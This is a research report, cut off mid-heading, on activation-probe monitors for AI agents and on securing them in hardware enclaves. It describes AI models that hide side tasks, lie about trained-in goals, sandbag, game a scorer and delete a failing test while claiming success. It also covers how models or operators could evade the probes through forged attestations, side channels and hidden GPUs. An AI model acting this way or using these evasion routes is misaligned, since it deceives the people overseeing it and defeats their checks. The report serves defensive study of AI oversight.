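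The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The best probes reached 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena. The best text monitors, language models that read the agent's visible messages and actions, reached 97.7% and 97.6%.

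These margins are small, but AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, and monitors with nearly the same AUROC can differ widely at the single threshold used in deployment. On BashArena, with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless steps, the EFC probe flagged 73% of the harmful steps, while the best text monitor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, flagged 35%.

The probes did not always do best. With Kimi K3 as the agent on SHADE-Arena, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 65.1% of harmful steps, and the best probe, EFC, flagged 64.5% at the same false positive rate. The ranking of the probes also changed from model to model, so a developer can't assume that an architecture chosen on one model will suit another. The linear probe flagged only 16.4% on Kimi K3, but it did best of the probes on NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra, where it flagged 45.6% and the EFC probe flagged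 29.1%.

Some features of the test favour the probes. The agent's secret instructions were still in its context when the probe read its activations, but the text monitors weren't shown them. An agent that formed a harmful aim by itself would have no such instructions in its context. The instructions probably don't explain the whole result, because the harmless examples include early steps from the same episodes, with the same instructions in context. The researchers also set each threshold on the same steps they used to measure recall, which a service can't do in advance. On BashArena they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" because the more general question caused too many false positives in long episodes, but someone monitoring a real agent won't know what form its misbehaviour will take.

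The comparison also leaves out text monitors that read the agent's written reasoning, which the researchers describe as the most powerful kind. They expect models' reasoning to become less informative and wanted a method that does not depend on it.

The training data also have limits. They are mostly artificial, other models wrote nearly all of the text, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning, although current agents reason at length. When the researchers left the reasoning in the context of the smallest Nemotron model, every probe's AUROC fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. On the largest Nemotron model, AUROC changed by less than two points, so this weakness may matter less for the models that most need monitoring. The probes also kept improving as training data was added, up to the full set.

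### The same denial from two models

The clearest evidence that activations contain information missing from the text comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular flaw. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so. Another model organism, which had no such goal, gave the same denial truthfully. With the reasoning removed, nothing in the text distinguished the lies from the honest denials. The axial probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials, with an AUROC of 99.5%.

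The probes also worked on falsehoods that nobody had planted for the experiment. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and on Kimi K3 the axial and EFC probes flagged all the deceptive answers and none of the honest ones. The researchers used only answers that a judge had rated extremely deceptive or extremely truthful, which made the test easier and excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers.

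Bird Labs was also by far the easiest of eight organisms to catch. AISI trained the other seven to have flaws such as inventing citations or assuming the user's gender, and each denied its flaw when asked. With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest denials, the axial probe caught 94% of the Bird Labs lies but only 5% to 50% of the lies from each of the others. The median over all eight was 40%. A much simpler method had a median of 39%. It compared how likely the model was to admit the lie with how likely it was to deny it when asked whether it had answered truthfully.

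The 5% is for a model organism that gives wrong answers to mathematics questions in English and denies underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it doesn't believe it has this goal when asked about it without context. When they put an example of the behaviour into the previous turn, the AUROC rose from 63% to 93%, which fits their explanation. This argument needs to be used carefully, because if researchers could reclassify every missed lie as a sincere belief, no result could count against the probe. The distinction also makes little practical difference to anyone who relies on the monitor, since it fails to flag the false denial in both cases.

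### Why an earlier study found much less

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, were far more pessimistic about the seven AISI organisms, which they had trained themselves, and concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets pass. Guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told models to lie, two activation probes reached medians of 0.85 and 0.81. On the organisms, whose lies came from training, the same two methods fell to 0.52 and 0.65. Only a language model that read the written reasoning still scored well, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that showed in the reasoning.

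Hollinsworth and colleagues retested one version of each of the seven organisms. Their axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 against honest answers to similar questions, compared with 0.75 for the better of the two earlier probes. The earlier probe reads one layer at one token. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single-layer linear probes on their own data, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the layer, so reading more layers and tokens accounts for between about half and all of the gap. The rest could come from the training data, which in the earlier study consisted of questions about which country a city is in, or from differences in the questions and base models, but nobody has separated these causes.

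The two studies' results also look further apart than they are because one study emphasises balanced accuracy, which depends on the threshold, and the other emphasises AUROC, which does not. On the seven AISI organisms alone, the axial probe's median recall at the 2% setting was 37%, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of roughly (0.37 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.68, compared with 0.65 for Cooney and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two groups set their thresholds on different data, but it suggests that the newer probe is much better at ranking lies above honest answers and still misses most lies at a threshold strict enough to use. Mistakes in setting the threshold can matter as much as the choice of probe. When Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier study of linear probes, they found a discrepancy in its threshold-setting code, and correcting it lowered recall from at least 96%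 to 73%.

Both studies kept only lies in which the model's reasoning mentioned the hidden behaviour, so neither provides much evidence about a model whose goal never appears in its reasoning. Cooney and colleagues add that training could probably give a model a harmful goal that it isn't aware enough of to report, even if it were honest. If such a model denied having the goal, it wouldn't be knowingly lying, so a probe would have no lie to detect.

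The results on agents are more relevant to a monitor in service than these interrogations, because the monitor reads the model while it acts. The Bird Labs organism gives a further reason to monitor every run. It pursues its goal only when a line in its instructions identifies the user as a business customer. When the line said the user was on the free plan, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. An auditor who questioned it only in that state would have learned nothing about how it behaves with business customers, whereas a monitor that covers every run would read the model in both states.

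### Thirty thousand alerts

When harm is rare, most alerts can be false even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the rate in the Bird Labs comparison was 3%. If agents take one million harmless steps a day, a probe with that 3% rate raises 30,000 false alerts. If there are also 100 harmful steps and the probe catches 94, about one alert in 320 is genuine. At two minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts.

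This problem doesn't show up in test results because harmful steps are common in tests. They made up 22% of the SHADE-Arena steps for Qwen3.5-397B and 45% of its BashArena steps. If 22% of the steps in the service were harmful, about nine in ten of the same probe's alerts would be correct. If 100 steps in a million were harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085% for one alert in ten to be correct, and recall would fall too. The lowest false positive rate at which Hollinsworth and colleagues report recall is 1%, more than ten times as high.

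Long tasks make this problem worse because each step can trigger a false alarm. The SHADE-Arena episodes of Qwen3.5-397B averaged 31 steps. If each step had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, 61% of harmless episodes of that length would contain at least one (1 − 0.97^31). False alarms probably cluster in certain tasks, so fewer users would be affected, but some would be interrupted repeatedly. A gate that blocks every flagged step could make an agent useless for those tasks. System administration is a likely example, since many BashArena tasks require an honest agent to change firewall settings.

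A cascade like the one Kramár and colleagues use would reduce the burden on staff by passing flagged steps to a language model first. A language model could handle three steps in every hundred, but only if its safety filter let it read them. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as a monitor, its safety filter blocked about half of the harmful steps from Qwen3.5-397B and 5% of the harmless ones. The system could treat a blocked request as a warning sign, but the blocked harmless steps would then cause false alarms. A commercial model reached over the internet would also be outside the enclave, so the attestation would no longer cover the whole decision.

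### Harm without a knowing falsehood

A falsehood probe responds to a conflict between what the model asserts and what it believes, so at any reasonable threshold it would miss harmful behaviour that involves no such conflict.

The probe is not built to catch an agent that has drifted from its role and sincerely believes it acted within it. After hours of work on moving a database, for example, an agent might come to treat itself as the administrator of the whole system and delete another team's backups, believing that its job covers this. If the monitor asks whether it did anything the user did not ask for, "No" is a sincere answer, and a low score would be correct. The definition of a knowing falsehood is also hard to apply to this agent. If the user's instructions plainly forbid touching the backups, the context contains clear evidence, so by the researchers' criterion the model counts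 as believing that it lacked permission. But an agent that has lost track of the instruction may have no such belief in its activations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been different. They expected the scorer to disqualify them for cheating, so a falsehood probe would at least have had something to detect.

An agent can also mislead with true statements, for example by deleting a failing test and reporting that all the tests in the project now pass. Hollinsworth and colleagues expressly exclude misleading truths from their target, so a probe that reads only the report is not built to flag it. The appended question may help if it asks whether the agent did anything unrequested. An agent that says no, knowing that the user wanted to keep the test, would be lying. But if the monitor asks whether the agent responded truthfully, the agent can sincerely say yes. Text monitors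 are not a dependable backup here. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a study of deception in written text, found that language models tend to treat factual accuracy as a sign of honesty.

A harmful command, such as one that wipes a disk, may come with no assertion, so a probe that reads only the command has no falsehood to detect. The agent monitor is built to catch such cases by appending a question, and the SHADE-Arena and BashArena results mostly concern such actions. The monitor still depends on the agent recognising that the user did not want the disk wiped. If the agent wipes it by mistake, or if the user asked for it, the denial is honest. Catching users with harmful requests requires a probe trained to detect misuse.

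### Models that work against the probe

Some models, when deliberately pushed to, can change their own activations in ways that lower a probe's score. This ability seems limited so far. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) found clear evidence of it in only three of ten models. *Rift* (2026) tested two models and found that their lies remained just as detectable from the activations when they were instructed to hide their deception. But those instructions were to act naturally and avoid suspicion, which is a weaker test than an attempt to defeat a particular probe.

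The agents in SHADE-Arena had instructions to be subtle, but they were not trying to defeat the probes, and Cooney and colleagues state that they did not train any model against their detectors. All the recall figures, including the 73%, are therefore estimates only for models that are not working against the probe. Recall against a model that is could be almost as high or close to zero.

The enclave can help a little by hiding the probe's parameters and scores from the model, which gives the model less to learn from. It can't undo changes to the model's internals that happened before deployment, such as those caused by training that weakens the probe. The verifier could still use an attestation to confirm which probe ran on which weights. To estimate how often that probe catches a model that resists it, the verifier needs results from people who have seriously tried to make the probe fail,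 and they would have to repeat the work for each new version of the model.

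## An operator with administrative control of the servers

An operator can defeat a monitor without influencing the model's activations, because it decides which programs its servers run and where their messages go. This section assumes that the operator controls the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the disks and the network, but does not physically access the machines. An operator with physical access could also attack the chips, which calls for other defences.

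Operators can have different reasons for interfering. A cloud company that sells access to someone else's model might switch off the probe because false alarms annoy its customers. The model's developer or the customers could ask for an attestation and move to another provider if it failed. An operator that wants the model for its own cyberattacks has no customers who could leave, and nobody outside sees the harmful runs. Evidence of tampering helps against this operator only if an outsider can demand it and act on it.

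### Prevented, revealed or unaffected

The table shows how the enclave affects eight actions an operator might take. It assumes the reference design and a verifier the operator doesn't control, and it leaves out key release for now.

| Operator's action | Effect of the enclave | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the probe | Reveals it | Software without the probe has a different measurement |
| Edit the probe | Prevents it while the enclave runs, reveals it after a restart | The host can't write to the enclave's memory, and an edited file changes the measurement |
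| Raise the threshold | Prevents it while the enclave runs, reveals it after a restart | The configuration file is within the measurement |
| Load other weights | Reveals it | The measurement covers a hash of the weights |
| Drop alerts | Reveals a gap, and can halt the model | The messages carry numbers, and the enclave waits for acknowledgements |
| Replay an old attestation | Reveals it | The old one lacks the verifier's new random number |
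| Cut the power | Does nothing | The host can always halt a machine, but the model stops too |
| Run a second copy without the monitor | Does nothing | An attestation describes only the enclave that produced it |

In most of these cases the operator can still go ahead, but it can't get the hardware to sign a false statement. It therefore has to show the verifier either a measurement that doesn't match the expected one or no attestation.

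Cutting the power stops the model and its monitor together, but an operator can still use it to suppress an alert if the enclave releases the answer before sending the alert. The enclave should send the alert first and wait for an acknowledgement before releasing the answer. After harmless runs, it should also send a message of the same size and wait for an acknowledgement, because the host could otherwise tell from the traffic which runs the probe had flagged. If an acknowledgement takes 50 milliseconds, every answer arrives that much later. A restart also wipes any message counter held only in memory, so the recipient should treat each start as a new session that begins with a new attestation.

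An operator can also hide genuine alerts among false ones without blocking any. If it finds a few harmless prompts that set off the probe, it can submit them thousands of times, and the enclave will sign all the resulting false alarms. This makes people less likely to respond to a genuine alert, and the enclave does not prevent it.

The verifier can test the alert path from outside by submitting prompts that the approved probe reliably flags and checking that the alerts arrive. Researchers at the security company Dragos used a similar method to test AI services' privacy promises. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, they sent the services nearly two million prompts containing planted credentials between July and November 2026. Attempts to use those credentials showed that data from at least three providers had leaked. OpenRouter, which passes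 requests on to many model providers, announces in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it is adapting the method for continuous checks. But test prompts reach only the machines that serve the public, so they can't expose a private copy of the model.

### A guardrail with a signed proof

The closest thing to a test of this design is the system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, which filters text rather than reading activations. Everything that enters or leaves the agent, including tool calls, passes through a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its configuration. The hardware measures the wrapper, and the agent's own prompts stay private. A user who receives a response can request the signed attestation and compare its measurement with one computed from the public code.

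The researchers built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) version of the technology. They then simulated three kinds of cheating by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification caught every change. The results show that the software carries out its checks correctly, but they don't measure how often a real operator would get caught. A hash comparison gives the same result each time, and a real operator would look for something the checks don't cover.

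Responses and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, which the researchers attribute to encryption and network proxies. Producing an attestation took another tenth of a second, and a user could verify it in about five milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour to rent, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one, mainly because the enclave has to keep the guardrail's whole software environment in memory. That ratio is probably a poor guide to the cost for a large model, since the baseline was a very small machine without a GPU.

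Two features of the paper's set-up limit what it can show about an operator with full control of the host. The adversary is whoever deploys the agent on a rented AWS machine, and the researchers trust AWS's hypervisor to measure the code correctly. An operator that controls the hypervisor would defeat this arrangement, so defending against such an operator requires a processor that measures the code itself, as Intel's and AMD's do. One of the guardrails also used a classifier, Llama Guard 3, that ran outside the enclave on a commercial service, so the user had to trust the service's result. A probe inside the enclave would avoid this problem.

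The researchers warn against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Publishing the guardrail also lets a malicious deployer search for harmful responses it misses. An activation monitor's weights and threshold could be kept secret from the operator, with only the measurement published, but outsiders would then have to rely on whoever had examined the probe.

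### Key release

A user of this system who finds a wrong measurement can disregard the answer, but the agent goes on running. Key release takes away the operator's option of running the model without the monitor. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the key holder is a "key broker", a service outside the enclave. With the reference design, the process would go as follows:

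1. The owner of the weights encrypts them and gives the operator only the encrypted file. The broker, which the operator must not control, gets the key and a list of acceptable measurements.
2. The operator starts a virtual machine, and the processor measures the software and settings it loads.
3. A program inside the virtual machine asks the broker for the key, and the broker replies with a new random number.
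4. The enclave generates a private key and a matching public key. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the public key, and the GPU signs a report on its own state.
5. The broker, acting as the verifier, checks the signatures, the random number and the firmware versions, and looks for the measurement on its list.
6. If everything is in order, the broker encrypts the weights key with the enclave's public key and sends it. The message crosses the operator's network, but only the enclave has the private key that opens it.
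7. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory, checks their hash, and starts the model together with the tap and the probe.

If the operator raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 before starting the machine, attestation alone doesn't stop the model from running, and the change is caught only if someone checks. With key release, the change alters the measurement in step 2, so the broker withholds the key in step 5 and the operator can't decrypt the weights. The same happens if the operator skips or edits the probe. Key release therefore makes attestation a condition for using the protected weights, and every run on them passes through the monitor as long as each step works. The operator can still run a different, unencrypted model on an ordinary server without contacting the broker.

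Key release therefore fails completely if the operator already holds an unencrypted copy of the protected weights. A developer that serves its own model is normally in this position, since training leaves unencrypted weights on its machines. It could encrypt one copy and give the key to an outside broker, but no attestation can prove that it has deleted all the others. In principle, it could train the model inside enclaves that write out only encrypted weights, but someone would then have to review and measure the training software too.

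The broker also can't take back a key it has released. If reviewers find a flaw in an approved monitor, the broker can remove its measurement from the list, but enclaves that are already running keep the key in memory. One remedy is a lease, under which the measured code erases the key and stops after a set number of tokens unless the broker renews the lease. At 1,000 tokens a second, a lease of ten million tokens lasts just under three hours. Counting tokens is safer than counting hours if the virtual machine gets the time from the host.

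NVIDIA states that its architecture does not protect against flaws in the application inside the enclave. NEAR AI, which sells confidential inference, had such a flaw in November 2026. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that an attacker used a vulnerability in SGLang, the program that served the models, to run code inside one inference server. The attacker could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. An operator would be better placed than this outside attacker to exploit a similar flaw because it controls the network around the enclave. If it could run code beside a monitored model, it could copy out the decrypted weights, and key release would then be useless.

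Publishing the code had not prevented the breach. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, writes that teemoon, an outside company, had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. Teemoon had flagged unprotected control functions in SGLang as early as August, but missed the two weaknesses that made them exploitable.

### Settings outside the measurement

The broker can reject a change only if the change affects something it checks. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) shows how easily a design can leave something unchecked. WhatsApp runs AI features such as message summaries inside AMD and NVIDIA enclaves so that its owner, Meta, can't read the messages. Before launch, the auditors found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

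In one case, the system loaded environment variables, settings a program reads when it starts, after the hardware took the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run code inside the enclave while the attestation still passed. The measurement also left out the tables that list a virtual machine's hardware for its operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have used false tables to read and write the enclave's memory. Either gap in an activation monitor would let the operator feed the probe harmless activations or copy the weights while the broker kept accepting the measurement.

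The attestation checks had other flaws. The system accepted the firmware's own report of its security updates, so compromised old firmware could pass as current. The attestation also contained no random number from the user's device. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could therefore have reused its attestation indefinitely, from a server anywhere.

Meta restricted the environment variables, added a boot program that verifies the hardware tables, and began reading the update level from a certificate signed by AMD. It also tied each attestation to a random number from the current connection. Before the launch, it fully resolved 16 of the issues and partly resolved four. It left the other eight, which were not serious, and explained why. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to implementation rather than to basic flaws in enclaves, but expects other deployments to repeat them.

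Phala, which employs Yin and Wang, has reported comparable gaps in its checks. According to its *dstack security update attestation pipeline hardening*, the verifier in Phala's dstack software did not enforce checks on the platform's security status by default. A Phala web service also displayed GPU attestations without verifying NVIDIA's certificates, and the platform did not enforce the link between an attested processor and its GPU. Phala rated the GPU issue as low in severity, but it could be serious for an activation monitor. A broker with the same gap might release the weights to a genuine processor enclave connected to an unprotected GPU, and the host might then be able to access the activations.

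Administrators' tools can cause the same kind of failure. On 31 May and 1 June 2026, an attacker exploited a missing ownership check in Phala's cloud control interface and changed the start-up scripts of roughly 100 confidential virtual machines. The new scripts ran inside the machines and sent out their decrypted secrets. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) states that the enclave hardware and the attestation chain were unaffected. Evidently, changing the script did not stop the machines from obtaining their secrets. If those secrets had included a weights key, the attacker could have decrypted the model elsewhere. An operator would not need the flaw that let the attacker reach other customers' machines, because it has access to such controls as part of its job.

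The remedy is to include every input in the measurement or have the measured code treat it as untrusted. Before approving a monitor, reviewers could change each setting one at a time and confirm that either the measurement changes or the enclave rejects the new value. They should include settings that administrators can change through a web page, which are easy to overlook in a code review.

### Connections to the wrong machine

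A new random number prevents the operator from presenting an old attestation, but the operator might still pass on a current one from a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections. The researchers found that an attacker can silently divert a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine, so that the client verifies the legitimate server but encrypts its data for the compromised one.

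The attack works because attestation identifies the software but not the particular server at the other end. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a high severity rating. It affects WhatsApp's system, so WhatsApp's earlier fix for replayed attestations evidently did not also fix this flaw.

A customer might verify an enclave that runs an approved probe while an unmonitored server handles the actual request. If the enclave signed every answer it produced and nothing else, the customer could detect an answer from the other server, but the prompt would already have reached that server.

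Diverting the broker's connection could do more damage, because the message contains the weights key. In the process above, the broker encrypts this key with a public key from the signed report, so a machine that intercepts the message can't decrypt it without the matching private key. This should be safer than trusting the connection, provided that the private key never leaves the enclave. But seven plausible bindings have already failed, so the exact protocol would need a formal analysis before anyone relied on it. The operator would also need a compromised machine to receive the connection, though one among the thousands in a data centre may be enough.

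### What the host can still observe

A host that can't alter an enclave may still be able to learn what the enclave is processing. The two share hardware such as caches, which hold recently used data, and the host controls when the enclave runs. An indirect route through which information leaks is called a "side channel". *TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, studied side channels on three generations of Intel server processors with TDX. The attacker in that study, like the operator considered here, controls the hypervisor but has no physical access.

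In one attack on Intel TDX, the host recovered much of what users had typed to a language model, even though the enclave's memory stayed encrypted throughout. The host needed only a single recording of which parts of memory the enclave used while the processor turned the prompt into tokens. The recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original with Llama 3.2 and 94.2% similar with Gemma 3. Intel excludes this kind of leakage from the threats TDX is meant to stop, so whoever writes the software inside the enclave has to prevent it.

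Exposing prompts to the host would be a serious failure for a service that promises private conversations, but it doesn't by itself weaken a monitor. The host in the study could observe the enclave but not tamper with it, so the tap would still copy the true activations and the probe would still compute the correct score. An operator monitoring its own harmful runs would also learn nothing from the prompts, because it wrote them.

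A leak can lead to a loss of control if the monitor depends on the leaked secret. An operator who had the probe's parameters could predict which runs would go unflagged. An operator who had the key that signs alerts could forge reassuring log entries, and one who had the weights key could run the model without any monitor. In a separate test, Hornetz and colleagues recovered an encryption key from a cipher implementation whose memory accesses depend on the key, a standard target in this research. They did not extract a probe or a model's weights, and they did not attack the GPU, where most of a large model's computation happens.

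Software can prevent some of these leaks by accessing memory in a pattern that doesn't depend on the secret. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer that does this and found the slowdown acceptable. The code that handles the monitor's keys should work the same way, and it is a much smaller program to rewrite. The researchers consider changes to Intel's hardware necessary to remove the cache side channels altogether.

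### Unmonitored copies

An operator with access to the unencrypted weights can run a second copy of the model on a machine without a probe, so it doesn't need to exploit any of these weaknesses.

To rule this out, a verifier has to account for the computing power that the attested enclaves are not using. If a data centre has N GPUs that each perform r operations a second, and the operator hides a fraction f of them, the time it takes to reach a total of L operations is:

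t = L / (f × N × r)

In Gloria Z's example, the operator hides 100 of 10,000 GPUs. At full speed, each performs 10^15 operations a second, so together they would reach the treaty limit of 10^24 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. At 40% of full speed, they would need about 289 days. To keep the hidden total below the limit for a year even at full speed, the verifier would have to account for about 99.7% of the GPUs, leaving at most 31 unaccounted for.

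That limit is meant for large training runs, and misuse of a finished model takes far less computing. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to generate one token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations. One server with eight GPUs, running at a tenth of full speed, could generate 4,000 tokens a second, or about 346 million a day. If a cyberattack by an agent took a million tokens, the server could carry out more than 300 a day. Over 116 days it would perform about 8 × 10^21 operations, which is less than 1% of the treaty limit, so accounting precise enough to enforce the treaty could still fail to detect the misuse.

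Random checks could find even a small number of hidden GPUs if those GPUs were on the verifier's list. Suppose the verifier picks 100 of the 10,000 GPUs at random each day and demands proof of what they are running. The chance of missing all eight hidden GPUs is about 92% on a single day, but only about 9% over thirty days. The proof would also have to cover what each GPU had been running recently. Otherwise the operator could stop the hidden job when the demand came, start an approved enclave and pass the check.

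Short gaps add up. If every GPU in the data centre were unaccounted for 1% of the day, or about 14 minutes, the total would equal 100 GPUs hidden all day. An operator could describe such gaps as maintenance. It would lose some of the time to loading the weights. Short windows on scattered machines would be awkward for training, but they might be long enough for an agent's task. A GPU missing from the list is a harder problem, because no one will ask it for an attestation. NVIDIA's identity keys let a verifier recognise each GPU that responds, but the verifier needs sales records or a count on site to get a complete list.

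Unmonitored copies can also result from carelessness. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker compromised a server at Phala, which sells inference inside enclaves. Miller, citing Phala's incident report, writes that the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. An outside developer had previously reported similar problems with Phala's production traffic. Miller concludes that "a TEE [trusted execution environment] only helps if it's used". The server could not have loaded a monitored model whose weights were under key release if the broker rejected machines in developer mode.

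If an operator has never held the unencrypted weights, key release makes hidden GPUs much less of a problem. The operator can still use them to run models it trained or downloaded, but not the protected one. The remaining danger depends on how much more harm the protected model could do than the best model the operator can get without a key. If a freely available model is nearly as capable, forcing the operator to monitor the protected one prevents little harm.

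## An adversary with physical access to the machines

Physical access gives an adversary powers that administrative control of the software doesn't. Key release depends on keys that stay inside the chips, and an operator that owns the building can try to extract them. Its staff can open a server, attach equipment and leave it in place for weeks without anyone outside noticing. A developer that owns its machines can do the same, while a technician or burglar may have only a few minutes.

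Chipmakers designed commercial enclaves mainly to resist hostile software. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes how server enclaves rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, even though many people adopt them precisely because they don't want to trust the operator. An inspector who relies on an enclave to monitor an AI company in the company's own building has the same problem.

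### What NVIDIA's protection covers

NVIDIA claims some physical protection for its GPU enclave. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats it covers, along with software attacks, cryptographic attacks and attempts to replay old data. Among physical attacks, it excludes only "sophisticated" ones. Its example of a basic attack is an interposer, a device that records the traffic on a connection inside a machine. NVIDIA aims to prevent an attacker with an interposer from learning anything from the link between the CPU and the GPU, or from the main memory.

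Gu and colleagues consider an adversary who may have physical access to the machine. This adversary can control the boot firmware, read the host's memory, interfere with traffic between the CPU and the GPU, install different GPU firmware, or pull a GPU out of its slot. Their threat model excludes opening the chip's package to probe the connections or memory inside, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

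Main memory is less well protected than the link. NVIDIA encrypts traffic on the link so that the same message looks different each time, and the receiver can detect altered or replayed messages. For main memory, NVIDIA relies on the CPU maker's encryption. On current server processors this encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produce the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues add that the move to server processors removed earlier protections against tampering and replay. Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks on memory from the threats they cover, so they don't share NVIDIA's goal for main memory.

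### Three attacks in the autumn of 2025

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on this memory encryption: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the server. According to Intel (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM affect its third-generation Xeon processors, which use DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extends WireTap's method to DDR5, which the next three Xeon generations use.

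In the WireTap attack, researchers obtained a signing key from a machine with Intel's SGX and forged attestations that passed Intel's verification software. They used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network, which gave them a secret meant only for genuine enclaves. The attack took less than 45 minutes and used less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves.

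The equipment for TEE.fail also cost less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the price at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", so installing every update had not protected it. They could use the key to sign any report. The essay describes a forged report with nonsense measurements that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

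The attack takes about 15 minutes according to the essay, and three according to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The difference matters to an intruder but hardly to an owner. Schneier also notes that the attacker has to compromise the operating system's kernel, which would be hard for an intruder, but an operator already controls the kernel.

The researchers defeated the GPU's attestation without a key from NVIDIA's chip, by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's checks while running without any enclave protection. Both used Phala's dstack software, which Phala has acknowledged did not enforce the link between a processor and its GPU. Enforcing it would probably not have stopped this attack, because someone who can forge the processor's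 report can name any GPU in it.

The researchers also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide that memory from someone with physical access to the hardware.

Neither Intel nor AMD has fixed the weakness. Intel says such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel has also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption through a microcode update, the usual way to fix a processor after it is sold. Machines already in service will therefore stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel and AMD processors, so their results are not direct evidence about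 Vera Rubin, a newer platform that also has the protection, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

### An attestation for a probe that never ran

An operator with a stolen attestation key can run a machine without the monitor and still show the verifier a valid signature on the right measurement. With only administrative control, the operator of such a machine would have to show a wrong measurement or provide no attestation.

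The operator can then exploit key release by forging the report that the broker checks and including a public key whose private half is on an ordinary server. The forged report passes the check, so the broker sends the weights key. The operator can decrypt the model and run it without a probe, which makes coverage of those runs 0.

The verifier's records would look normal, because the forged report contains the broker's latest random number. The operator also holds the key that signs alerts and log entries for the fictitious enclave, so it can supply a correctly numbered series of low scores. Test prompts wouldn't reach an unmonitored copy that the operator kept for its own use. If someone discovered that the attestation key had been stolen, Intel could revoke it, but the operator would still have the weights.

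Some forgeries might leave indirect traces. Each Intel report identifies the processor that issued it, so a verifier could become suspicious if hundreds of enclaves appeared to run on one processor. But an operator that wants to misuse a finished model may need only one forged enclave.

Spreading a model across more sites increases this risk. The essay points out that adding operators makes a secret harder to keep, because it can leak from any of them, although it also makes a false result easier to catch, because one honest operator can expose it by repeating the computation. The weights key is such a secret, and one leak is enough to produce an unmonitored copy. If 20 sites hold the key and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

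### Reading the probe's secrets

Physical access might also let an owner read the probe's weights and threshold, which would do less damage than a forged attestation. The approved probe would still run on the model's true activations, and the attestations would still be accurate. Recall against this owner might fall sharply, but the developer could restore some of it by training a new probe. Other adversaries would face the same probe as before. A new probe wouldn't help against forged attestations, because the harmful runs would never reach it.

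Chuang and colleagues extracted cryptographic keys, not the parameters of a classifier, so their results don't show how easily an owner could read a probe. But they do show that protecting the attestation key alone would not be enough. In a test on Secret, a blockchain that uses SGX, they took a node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key, without forging an attestation. An owner who extracted the weights key in the same way could run the model without a monitor, even though all the enclave's attestations had been true.

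### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

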